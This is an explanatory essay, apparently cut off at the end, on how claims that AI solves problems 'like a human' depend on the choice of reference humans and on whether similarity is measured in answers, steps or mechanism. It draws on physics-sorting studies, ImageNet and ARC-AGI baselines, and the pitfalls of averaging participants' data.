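# Which Humans and Which Similarity Count When AI Problem Solving Is Called Humanlike

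## What it means to say an AI solves problems like a human

People call an artificial intelligence (AI) system humanlike when it seems to do a mental task the way a person does. The word covers different findings. A system may get as many puzzles right as people do, make the mistakes people make, explain its answers in similar terms, or process information in stages that resemble stages in the brain. Most of the systems discussed today are language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and write text in reply to a request. The vocabulary for comparing them with people is older and comes largely from psychologists, linguists and philosophers who wanted to compare adults with infants, people with other animals, and theories of the mind with the mind itself.

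The comparison has practical uses. If a machine processes images roughly as people do, researchers can run experiments on it that would be unethical or too expensive with people, such as disabling part of its network to find out which abilities it loses (Firestone, 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*). Some researchers also hope to use language models as stand-ins for the people who answer surveys and take part in experiments. The comparison also matters to engineers and users who want to predict failures. Firestone cites image classifiers that made mistakes nobody would expect from a person who recognises ordinary objects well, such as labelling an overturned school bus on a snowy road a snowplow and an umbrella with a honeycomb pattern a chainlink fence.

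Firestone mentions machines that could solve college-level mathematics problems but failed to add seven ones. People naturally expect a machine that can do the first to do the second, because a student could. These examples date from 2020 or earlier, but anyone who trusts a machine with an easy task because it can do a hard one is still assuming that it resembles people, and that assumption should be checked.

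### Four blanks

"This system solves problems like a human" is too vague to check. A version that somebody could test has four blanks in it:

> On [these tasks], the system resembles [these people], taken [on average, or one by one], in its [answers, steps or mechanism].

A careful claim that an AI solves problems like a human describes the skill and background of the people it is compared with, and the conditions under which they took the test. These details matter because a chess program might play like a weekend club member but nothing like a grandmaster. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics are very suspicious of machines' scores but show very little suspicion about how the human participants were chosen and scored. One result is anthropofabulation, a bias Buckner named in 2013, in which critics score a machine against an inflated picture of what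 people can do.

Whether an AI counts as humanlike can depend on whether it is compared with the average of a group of people or with the individuals in it. Suppose half of the reference humans always guess heads and the other half always guess tails. A system that guesses heads half the time and tails half the time matches their average exactly, but no individual in the group behaves that way.

Claims that an AI solves problems like a human can refer to three main kinds of similarity. Output match is similarity in the answers, including which answers are wrong. Process match is similarity in the steps, strategies or effort that lead to the answers. Mechanism match is similarity in the internal states and computations that produce the behaviour.

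One system can make one version of the claim true and another false. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about small coloured grids: the solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave these puzzles as tables of numbers to o3, a model from the company OpenAI, and compared it with people whom earlier researchers had recruited online. Fill in the template with the average participant and with answers, and the claim comes out true, at least if the share of correct answers is all that counts. With access to a programming tool, o3 got 75.6% right, and people got 73.0%. Now replace "answers" with "steps". About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the idea the puzzle's designers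 had in mind, against about 7% for people, and the claim looks false. (It is not quite secure. Beger and colleagues could not classify roughly 19% of the human rules, and if every one of those were a bad rule the gap would nearly close.)

How the task is presented also matters. When o3 received the same puzzles as pictures, as the people had, it got 29.2% right, so even the claim about answers fails. Where that claim does hold, it is weak, because two solvers can both score 75% and miss different puzzles. Error consistency can detect this by measuring how much two solvers agree item by item beyond what chance would produce.

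### How developers train a language model

The system's name can also be ambiguous, because developers make a language model in stages and a claim that holds at one stage may fail at the next.

Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. This reduces a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that word. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. After an enormous number of these corrections, the result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. It continues whatever text it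 receives, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Because people wrote most of the training text, predicting it well requires anticipating how people write, including their mistakes, which gives some reason to expect humanlike answers.

Post-training turns a base model into something more useful, such as an assistant. Developers may train the model on examples of good replies, and then they often use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scores can come from human ratings, or from automatic checks when the task is a mathematics problem with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. For example, if a model attempts a problem 16 times and 4 attempts end in the right number, training raises the probability of the word choices in those 4 attempts and lowers it for the other 12.

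Models trained heavily with rewards for checked answers often come to write out a long working text before they answer. Researchers call these systems reasoning models (o3 is one) and the working text a reasoning trace. In the simplest form of this training, the check covers only the final answer, so any method that reaches it earns the same reward, whether or not a person would use it. This is a reason to suspect that reasoning models might drift away from human methods, but it is not yet evidence that they do. Reading the trace does not settle the question either, because the computation that produces each word happens inside the network, and the written steps may omit part of it.

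### Performance and competence

A test score is evidence about a solver's ability, but it doesn't always match that ability. Psychologists and linguists therefore distinguish performance, which is what a solver does, such as its score on a test, from competence, which is the underlying knowledge or general ability that the tester wants to learn about. Firestone credits the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, and one of his examples is a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" even though she knows the past tense perfectly well.

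Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about what gravity will do. This could be because they do not know that objects fall, but poor control of their hands would explain it just as well. To avoid relying on hand control, psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

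Allowing for a solver's limits does not always reveal hidden ability. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers had human parents raise one, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case for a real difference between the species.

With machines the mistake can go in either direction. An image classifier often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually name things more freely, and that alone could make the two disagree. A system can also score well without the ability the test was designed to measure, which is how Beger and colleagues read o3's results on the text version of the puzzles. Firestone proposes changing the test until people and machines face comparable limits. But researchers who blame a machine's failure on surface limits also need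 a separate measure that could prove them wrong, because otherwise their explanation could excuse any failure. The infant psychologists had such a measure in looking time.

### Same answers, different procedures

In 1982 David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, named three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information: the computational, the algorithmic and the implementational (*Marr's Three Levels*). A computational description states which output belongs to which input, and LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, a textbook chapter, assigns this level a formal vocabulary for input-output mappings. An algorithmic description gives the procedure that produces the output from the input, and an implementational one describes the physical system that carries out the procedure. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had a similar scheme, with levels he called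 semantic, syntactic and physical, and Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, adds parallel versions by Newell and Anderson. *Marr's Three Levels* finds Marr's analysis promising but misleading.

In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn sets two standards for a theory of how a person thinks. A theory is weakly equivalent to the person if it accounts only for the input and output that a laboratory can observe. It is strongly equivalent if it also gives the procedure the person uses to get from one to the other. The same standards can be applied to an AI system compared with a person. Arithmetic shows why Pylyshyn wanted the stronger standard. A computer that adds with binary digits and special-purpose operations gets the same sums as a schoolchild who adds the way her teacher taught her, although their procedures differ.

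The sorting programs in *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) are a cleaner example. Quicksort and Mergesort always sort a list of numbers into the same order, but by different methods. Quicksort picks one item, such as the first, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats this within each group. Mergesort repeatedly halves the list until only single items remain, then joins the pieces by comparing the items at the front of two pieces and taking the smaller each time.

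Given the list 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, both programs return the numbers 1 to 8 in order, Quicksort after 13 comparisons and Mergesort after 15. Given the numbers 1 to 8 already in order, both return the list unchanged, but Quicksort needs 28 comparisons and Mergesort only 12. The programs are weakly equivalent because they return the same results, but not strongly equivalent because they use different procedures. An observer who sees only the finished lists cannot tell them apart, but one who also times them might, since the ordered list slows Quicksort down and speeds Mergesort up. Pylyshyn emphasizes this kind of evidence, noting that psychologists time people's responses, track their eyes and ask them to think aloud because many procedures could produce the same answers.

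Geirhos and colleagues conclude that similar output is necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. However, a difference in output counts against a shared strategy only if both solvers worked under comparable constraints. Infants and adults, for example, may both know that things fall and still behave differently with a toy.

Marr's levels only partly match the kinds of similarity that can fill the last blank in the template. Output match bears on the computational level and process match on the algorithmic level. Testing for mechanism match requires looking inside the system, and the findings may concern the algorithm or only the hardware. Mergesort, for example, is the same algorithm when it runs on two different chips.

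### Block's lookup table

One of Pylyshyn's puzzles about an old calculator is why it finds the logarithm of 1 especially quickly. It may have stored the answer. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every answer. He was arguing against a view that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The view is that intelligence in conversation is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

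Block imagines programmers who start with all the conversations that people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because English has finitely many words and people can type only so many in an hour. The programmers keep the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as a particular person would (Block suggests his Aunt Bertha), and record them on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth.

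Block's imagined machine can keep up a conversation for the full hour, whatever the judge says, but he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because every clever line came from the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He doesn't think the processing has to be human. If Martians behaved just as we do but had a quite different psychology, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

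So a system could be intelligent without following humanlike steps. Block's machine supports a narrower conclusion about humanlikeness than the one he drew about intelligence. Its replies could match Aunt Bertha's word for word for the whole hour, and it would have arrived at none of them the way she does, so matching answers, however many, cannot establish how a system produced them.

The main objection to Block's machine, which stores sensible conversations, is that nobody could build it. Block does the arithmetic himself. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues estimated that English has on the order of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words. If we arbitrarily suppose that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings, more than the number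 of particles in the universe. Block answers that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, which a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute. He also suspects that size is less of an obstacle than it looks. A branching tree would avoid storing the same openings repeatedly, and the vocabulary could be limited to the 850 words of Basic English. Real people also misread, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do could manage with fewer conversations and some tricks. He admits that these savings would only delay the combinatorial explosion.

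*Behaviorism and psychologism* raises a different objection, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If this is right, it weakens Block's argument about intelligence. The narrower point about procedures still holds, because the two sorting programs establish it without an impossible machine.

The physical objection has some force for AI systems that people can build. No real computer can store a reply to every possible conversation, so a system that handles a wide range of questions nobody has asked before must be working something out. But a computer can store the answers to a fixed test. Even if every answer to the 480 ConceptARC puzzles filled a 30 by 30 grid, the largest size in this family of puzzles, the answers would come to 432,000 numbers, which any phone could store. A perfect score on a public test therefore doesn't rule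 out lookup, unless the testers have good reason to think the questions were new to the system. Ruling out lookup also leaves many other possible procedures. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, can both sort lists that nobody has sorted before, but they do it in different ways.

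## Choosing novices, experts or the general population as the comparison

The first choice about the reference humans is their skill level, because experts and novices often understand the same problem differently.

### How novices and experts sort physics problems

The best-known evidence comes from physics. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) compared eight advanced doctoral students, the experts, with eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics, the physics of forces and motion. Everyone sorted the same 24 textbook problems, presented on cards, into groups according to how they would be solved. They could not use pencil and paper, so they could not solve the problems first. Afterwards they sorted the cards again and explained their groups.

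Experts made 8.4 groups on average and novices 8.6. Both sorted the problems into nearly the same groups the second time, so neither was sorting at random. The experts were slower the first time, taking about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices.

Novices and experts grouped very different problems together. All eight novices paired two problems about spinning objects, describing them as "rotational things", and seven of the eight paired two problems about blocks on sloping planes. The problems in each pair share surface features, meaning their objects, keywords and layout. Six of the eight experts paired problems that had no obvious objects or wording in common but that a physicist would solve with the same law, such as the conservation of energy. Chi and colleagues call this underlying law the deep structure. Of the 20 categories used by more than one expert or more than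 one novice, experts and novices shared only five.

For a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the physical laws varied separately. Two of the problems differed only in the question at the end. In an invented example, two problems might describe the same block sliding down the same slope, with one asking for the force on the block and the other for its speed at the bottom. Someone sorting by objects would group them together, while a physicist might well separate them.

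A novice who had taken one course sorted the new problems entirely by their surface features. He put two problems under conservation of energy because they mentioned energy, although the solution depended on momentum. A physics professor classified all but one of the 20 problems as the researchers did. A fourth-year physics student fell in between: he sorted by physical laws, but then split the force problems by the objects in them.

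This second study rests on a few individuals, and the first had only 16 participants. "Expert" is also a matter of degree. The experts in the first study were doctoral students. In the second, Chi and colleagues describe a graduate student who disagreed with their classification on four problems, while the professor disagreed on one.

"Novice" is an equally loose term. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, credits the 1981 paper by Chi and colleagues with firmly establishing the contrast between surface features and deep structure, and with prompting many follow-up studies. But when Mason and Singh gave sorting tasks to three introductory classes, using some of the original problems, their findings contrasted with those of the 1981 paper. They report this in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*.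 Their related paper, *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, reports that each class had more than a hundred students and treats expertise as something that varies within a class. A beginners' course may therefore include people who sort rather like experts, which is one reason to consider variation between individuals separately.

A language model given the same cards could sort them like either group of people. Putting the merry-go-round with the rotating disk would match the undergraduates, and grouping the problems by physical law would match the doctoral students.

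### One change, two verdicts

Skill also changes which problems people get wrong. For simplicity, suppose all novices always fail the same 40 of 100 problems, and all experts always fail the same 5 of those 40. A model's resemblance to either group can then be measured as the share of problems on which the model and the group are both right or both wrong.

Novices fail 40 of 100 problems, and experts fail 5 of those 40. Early in its training, a model fails exactly the problems that the novices fail, so it agrees with them on all 100. It agrees with the experts on 65, the 60 that everybody solves and the 5 that everybody fails. Later the model fails only the experts' 5, so it agrees with the experts on all 100 problems and with the novices on 65.

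| Stage | Problems the model fails | Agreement with novices | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 100% | 65% |
| Midway | 20 | 80% | 85% |
| Late | 5 | 65% | 100% |

The middle row is for a model that still fails the experts' 5 problems and 15 of the other 35 that novices fail. If the model fails *k* of the novices' 40 problems, including the experts' 5, its agreement with novices is 60 + *k* per cent and its agreement with experts is 105 − *k* per cent. Each additional problem the model solves therefore lowers its agreement with novices by one point and raises its agreement with experts by one point.

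Two researchers could correctly report that training made the same model more humanlike and less humanlike if they compared it with different groups of people. So when a study finds that post-training moved a model away from people, researchers need to check whether it moved the model towards more skilled people.

### The human error rate on ImageNet

For years the main contest for image classifiers used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels from 1,000 categories. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, obtained the usually cited human error rate of 5.1% from one person.

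The score is the top-5 error. The solver may name up to five categories for each photograph, and makes an error if none of them is correct. The annotator who scored 5.1% practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 others. A second annotator practised on 100, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the classifier that won the 2014 contest, had error rates of 6.8% and 5.8% on the same two samples. It therefore made more errors than the first annotator and about half as many as the second. Untrained people would presumably have done worse than both annotators, since Russakovsky and colleagues found the task extremely challenging for them.

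The next year, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a classifier with a top-5 error of 4.94%, which was, to its authors' knowledge, the first published result to surpass humans on this challenge. The paper also cautions that the result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general. Even on this dataset the margin is thin. With 1,500 photographs, the practised annotator's true error rate could be anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2% because of sampling error alone.

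Russakovsky and colleagues attribute about 18 of that annotator's errors, roughly a quarter, to not realising that the right category was on the list. Without those errors, the annotator's error rate would have been about 3.9%, and the 2015 classifier would not have beaten it. Almost half of the less practised annotator's errors had the same cause. In the previous section's terms, the score measures performance with an awkward list of 1,000 options and probably understates competence at recognising objects.

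Combining the annotators' answers changes the human error rate again. Both annotators labelled 204 of the photographs, and there were only 5 that neither got right. If an image counts as correct when either person got it right, the human error rate is 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images.

ImageNet's labels are uncertain too. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images contained objects from more than one category, and 3.8% contained none from the list. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only about 5 wrong labels among their 1,500 photographs. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two checks covered different images and Volkov and colleagues also revised the category definitions. But if the test photographs have similar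 faults, the annotator's 5.1% error rate counts some correct labels as errors.

### How recent benchmarks choose the person to beat

Newer projects are more explicit about their reference humans, but they have made very different choices.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) test skill at designing AI experiments and interpreting the results. They recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, had at least two of them attempt each of eight tasks, and used the best attempt on each as the baseline. The main score is a multiplier that compares computing time. If the expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor to reach a result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

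Taking the best attempt makes the baseline harder to beat, and the more people try, the harder it gets. If *n* people are drawn at random from a population, the best of them ranks on average above a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of it, which is the 67th percentile for two people, the 75th for three and the 91st for ten. TasteVal had 24 experts, about three per task, so its baseline is roughly an expert in the top quarter of those Jaffe and Sherburn could recruit. Luck also affects a single attempt, so the best attempt need not come from the best researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the multiplier depends on their baseliners' skill.

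The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests of general intelligence for AI, first chose a demanding reference player and later a less demanding one. Its test consists of 135 small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the test, scores each level as (*h*/*a*)², up to a limit, where *h* is the number of actions a reference person took and *a* is the number the AI took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

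About ten members of the public try each game, and AI was at first compared with the second-best of them on each level. The median replaced the second-best in April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Suppose ten people finish a level in 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 24, 26, 30, 35 and 40 actions, and an AI takes 48. Against the second-best player, the AI scores (12/48)², or about 6%. With an even number of players, the new rule uses the higher of the two middle counts, here 24, so the AI's score rises to (24/48)², or 25%, for the same play.

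ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old reference let luck affect the score, because one early choice in a game could rule out the shortest route however well someone played afterwards. It says the median reflects more typical play. It puts the net effect of switching to the median and raising the limit on each level's score at about half a percentage point for both people and AI, and calls this marginal. That is debatable for the leading models of the time, because the best of them had scored 0.37% when the test came out in March. Scores have since risen a great deal, and the choice of reference player can matter more when a system is in the middle of the scale.

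Even the new reference is better than a typical member of the public. ARC Prize's scoring rules take the median of only the people who complete a level. In one of the 25 public games, only 2 of 14 players finished, so the rule would make the slower of those two the reference for the last level. ARC Prize's table of the public games adds up to 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) finished the game. ARC Prize also describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which is true in the sense that at least two people beat each one. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about the previous test, saying that its author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the set used to rank AI systems.

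*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes sampling people much more widely. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the whole range of human mental abilities. The comparison group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. It includes only educated adults because many abilities that matter in real situations develop fully only in adulthood and usually through schooling. Testers would place an AI system on the human distribution for each of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition.

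The proposed sample would cost far more than two annotators, and its percentiles would show only how many people a system outscores. Burnell and colleagues say that their framework covers what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system could score at the human median while using methods that no person uses.

### Country and language

A representative sample has to represent a particular population. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and two colleagues argued that psychologists had based general claims about people on samples mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and that people in these societies are often unusual compared with the rest of the world.

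People also differ on some tasks where neither answer is wrong. Asked which two of a train, a bus and a railway track belong together, some choose the train and the bus because both are vehicles, and others choose the train and the track because trains run on tracks. Psychologists have found that the share of people giving each answer varies by country. As with the physics cards, people group things by different features, but here neither choice shows greater skill.

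In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) found that language models' performance on cognitive tasks most resembled that of people from WEIRD societies. The resemblance fell quickly with cultural distance from those societies (r = −0.70), so cultural distance accounts statistically for about half of the variation in resemblance. Even the closest match may not be very close, though. Atari and colleagues also found that the models' answers to psychological questionnaires were outliers beside large sets of answers from many cultures, and other researchers argue that the models have response patterns of their own that fit no human group.

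These findings concern models from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025), which compared five models' answers with the World Values Survey, gives a reason to expect the bias to persist. Much of the training text comes from the internet, and people outside WEIRD countries are less likely to be literate, to be online, or to have writing that AI companies can easily access. This comparison is weaker evidence here than the cognitive tasks because it concerns values rather than problem solving, but the explanation applies to both.

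If researchers recruit reference humans for convenience, and those people come from the same countries as most of the training text, the model may look humanlike because the sample and the text share a culture. Testing in English would probably strengthen this effect, because it limits who can take part and determines which training text is most relevant. The ARC-AGI-3 players varied in age, income and education, but they all came to one testing centre in San Francisco. Although the designers built the games around basic knowledge that everyone should share, people who have never played video games might still need more actions. With a median of about ten players, a few such people could change the reference.

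### Matching the conditions of the test

Two groups of equally skilled people can also score differently because one had more time, better tools or a stronger reason to try. AI companies often leave such details out. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, note that some company reports claim scores "above human average" without making clear how expert those humans were. Their requirements for human baselines work well as a checklist outside chemistry and biology:

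- How many people took the test, what were their qualifications, and how did the testers recruit them?
- What did they score, how uncertain is that score, and how did their test differ from the AI's?
- How much time and which resources did they have, what motivated them, and how long did a typical question actually take?

The standard covers only reporting, so a poor baseline could pass if the report described it fully. But readers can use the reported details to judge how far to trust the comparison. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, 15 experts average 62%, with a confidence interval from about 52% to 72%. Without the interval, a report could present a model's 66% as better than expert, which the data would not support.

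Pay affects how hard participants try. The ARC-AGI-3 players got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, and some rushed through many games looking for easy ones. The testers excluded those sessions. Across all the candidate games, unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone prompted them to stop. This suggests that many people gave up early, so the 42% completion rate on the public games may partly reflect motivation. McCaslin and colleagues warn that weak motivation can produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more capable, or more dangerous, than it is.

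Tools can matter more than anything else on the list. A harness is extra software that manages a model's memory and gives it tools. For its official ranking at launch, ARC Prize tested models without a harness because the human players had no tools or special preparation either. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers built by hand. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways. A comparison between people and Opus 4.6 on the first game is meaningless unless it specifies the model's setup.

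A comparison can also give people and models equal amounts of one resource but unequal amounts of another. TasteVal gave both the same computing budget, the same time limit and the same AI assistant to write the code. The people also did 4 to 16 hours of paid reading beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an average human run, and Jaffe and Sherburn think that spending the same money on the model could improve its results substantially. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether computing time or money is the scarce resource.

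Burnell and colleagues ask for the same instructions, answer format and access to tools on both sides. That is a sensible default, but identical materials can be harder for one side than the other. The ImageNet annotators saw 13 example photographs per category, while GoogLeNet had learned from the full training set. Russakovsky and colleagues trace a few human errors to the small number of examples. For instance, an annotator could rule out the right breed for a brown dog because every example had a black coat. o3's scores on ConceptARC depended heavily on whether it got the puzzles as numbers or as pictures. In cases like these, testers may have to adapt the task for one side, and the checklist at least requires them to disclose it.

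### What each baseline is good for

Novices are a good comparison group for questions about learners. A program meant to anticipate pupils' mistakes, or to play a pupil so that teachers can practise, needs a model that makes the mistakes beginners make. Novices also make more errors, which gives researchers more to compare. The worked example has 40 novice errors but only 5 expert errors, too few to distinguish a real resemblance from luck with much confidence. However, a model can stop resembling novices simply by improving.

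Experts make more sense when the question is whether a system could do skilled work or give a malicious user specialist help. McCaslin and colleagues think expert performance is often the most informative baseline for chemical and biological tests. But experts are expensive, so samples tend to be small, and they can also fail at demanding tasks. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked scientists who had not written the questions to predict the results of recent experiments. The scientists were right about 20% of the time, and the models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%.

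The models look like experts on accuracy. But the scientists also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Recruiting experts is therefore useful for more than setting a target score, because experts can show how a skilled person tells a reliable prediction from a guess.

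The best of several experts is the right comparison for claiming that AI exceeds skilled people at a task, or for forecasting how quickly it could speed up research, but it poorly represents how people usually solve problems.

The general population is a suitable comparison for broad claims about human-level intelligence. It also suits the use of models in place of survey respondents, if the sample comes from the population the survey is about. It suits concerns about surprising failures too, because users mostly judge machines by what an ordinary person could do. It is less useful for specialist tasks. Adults who have never studied mechanics could sort Chi and colleagues' cards, but their groups would reveal little about how people solve mechanics problems.

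Calling a strategy non-human requires the widest sample of people, because the label means that none of the reference humans is known to use it. If the eight undergraduates from 1981 were the only reference humans, a model that grouped two problems with no objects in common might have looked alien, even though six of the eight doctoral students did the same.

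## Choosing between the average person and individual people

Researchers can average their reference humans' answers and compare the system with the result, or compare the system with each person separately. Most psychological experiments report averages, according to *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter on fitting models to data from several people. Averaging smooths out slips and lucky guesses, but sometimes the average doesn't describe anyone in the group.

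### Matching the average and none of its members

Suppose a test has ten problems of type A and ten of type B. Half of the people who take it solve every A problem and fail every B problem, and the other half do the reverse. The group's average is 50% on each type. A model that has an independent 50% chance of solving each problem matches both averages but resembles no one in the group. Each person solves either none or all ten of the A problems, while the model solves between three and seven of them in about nine runs out of ten.

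The negative log-likelihood is one measure that reveals the mismatch. Researchers compute −ln *p* for each response, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person did, and average the results. A lower average means better prediction. Language-model training uses the same formula as its penalty, but there the model predicts the next word of a text instead of a person's answer in an experiment. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to test language models on the responses of more than 200,000 participants in psychology experiments.

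In the example, the coin-flip model has a negative log-likelihood of −ln 0.5, or 0.693, on every response. A second model is told which half of the group each person belongs to and assigns a probability of 0.99 to the actual outcome each time, so its negative log-likelihood is 0.01. A third model isn't told this but infers each person's half from their first answer. Its negative log-likelihood is 0.693 on that answer and about 0.01 on each of the other 19, for an average of 0.04. The third model starts with no more information about the person than the coin-flip model, but it does better because it treats the group as a mixture of two kinds of people.

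A low negative log-likelihood shows that a model predicts people well, but not that it acts like one of them. A model that acted as if everyone were an A solver, again with a probability of 0.99, would behave like half of the group. Yet its average would be 2.3, far worse than the coin flip, because each response from the other half scores 4.6.

### How children add

For about 15 years, psychologists accepted the min model of how first and second graders add small numbers. In this model, a child starts from the larger number and counts up by the smaller one, so for 3 + 6 she thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". The time she needs should then rise linearly with the smaller number, and psychologists in Europe and North America repeatedly found that it did.

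In *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (1988), Siegler describes the study that led him to reject the model. The study, which he reported in 1987, recorded how long kindergarteners, first graders and second graders took to solve simple additions and how they said they had solved them. When he averaged the times over all trials, they rose in a straight line as before. But the children reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. They described five approaches in all, including counting from one and remembering the answer, and most children used at least three.

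Siegler then sorted the times by the strategy the child had reported. When children reported the min strategy, the min model accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than on the data as a whole. When they reported another strategy, it never accounted for as much as 40%. This supports the children's reports, which might otherwise be doubted because children can misdescribe what they do. In a later study by Siegler and a graduate student, some children said they had counted from one after audibly starting at the larger number.

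An average can hide the strategies completely. In an invented example, children add only doubles, such as 4 + 4, and never use the min strategy of counting up from the larger number. Half the time they remember the answer, which takes 2 seconds, and half the time they count from one, at a second per number. The two times are 2 and 4 seconds for 2 + 2, 2 and 6 for 3 + 3, and 2 and 8 for 4 + 4, so the averages are 3, 4 and 5 seconds. The min strategy would produce the same averages if a child needed one second to start and one second for each count.

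The problem came from averaging over each child's own trials. Looking at each child separately would not have exposed it, because the min model had also fitted individual children's times. Similarly, an AI system that always counted up from the larger number could closely match the children's average times, even though the children reported using that strategy on only about a third of the trials.

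### Curves that change shape

Averaging can also produce a learning pattern that no individual shows. The textbook chapter simulates 100 learners who all perform at chance until the task suddenly makes sense to them, and who then improve at a nearly constant rate. The timing of this insight varies widely, and one of the learners plotted takes 80 trials to start improving. Yet the average curve rises smoothly from the start. A 1953 experiment in which rats learned to tell brightnesses apart had almost the same results.

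In 1956 the psychologist William Estes worked out which curves keep their shape when averaged. A curve does so if each of its adjustable numbers either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the horizontal axis, such as the amount of practice. For example, averaging several straight lines *a* + *bx* gives another straight line, with the average *a* and the average *b*. Exponential curves such as *a* + *b*e<sup>−*cx*</sup> don't meet this condition, because *c* is inside the exponent.

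For example, suppose two learners both start out getting everything wrong. The first learner's error rate halves with every session, and the second's falls by a tenth. Their average error rate is 70% after one session, 53% after two, and about 43% after three. The average falls by 30%, then 24%, then 19%, so the group appears to learn more and more slowly, even though each learner's error rate keeps falling by the same proportion.

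Psychologists made this kind of mistake about practice in general. They long believed that improvement follows a power law, in which proportional gains shrink as practice accumulates. In 2000, Heathcote and colleagues found that an exponential curve fit individual people's data best, and they blamed the power law's earlier popularity on averaged data.

A different way of averaging sometimes avoids the distortion. For response times, researchers can find the time that cuts off each person's fastest 10% of answers, then the fastest 30%, and so on, and average each cut-off across people. This preserves the shape of individual distributions better than pooling everyone's times.

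### The noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently on another day, so even a perfect model would not get a perfect score. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score a model could be expected to reach. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a correlation of 0.6 with human judgments is poor or close to the best possible.

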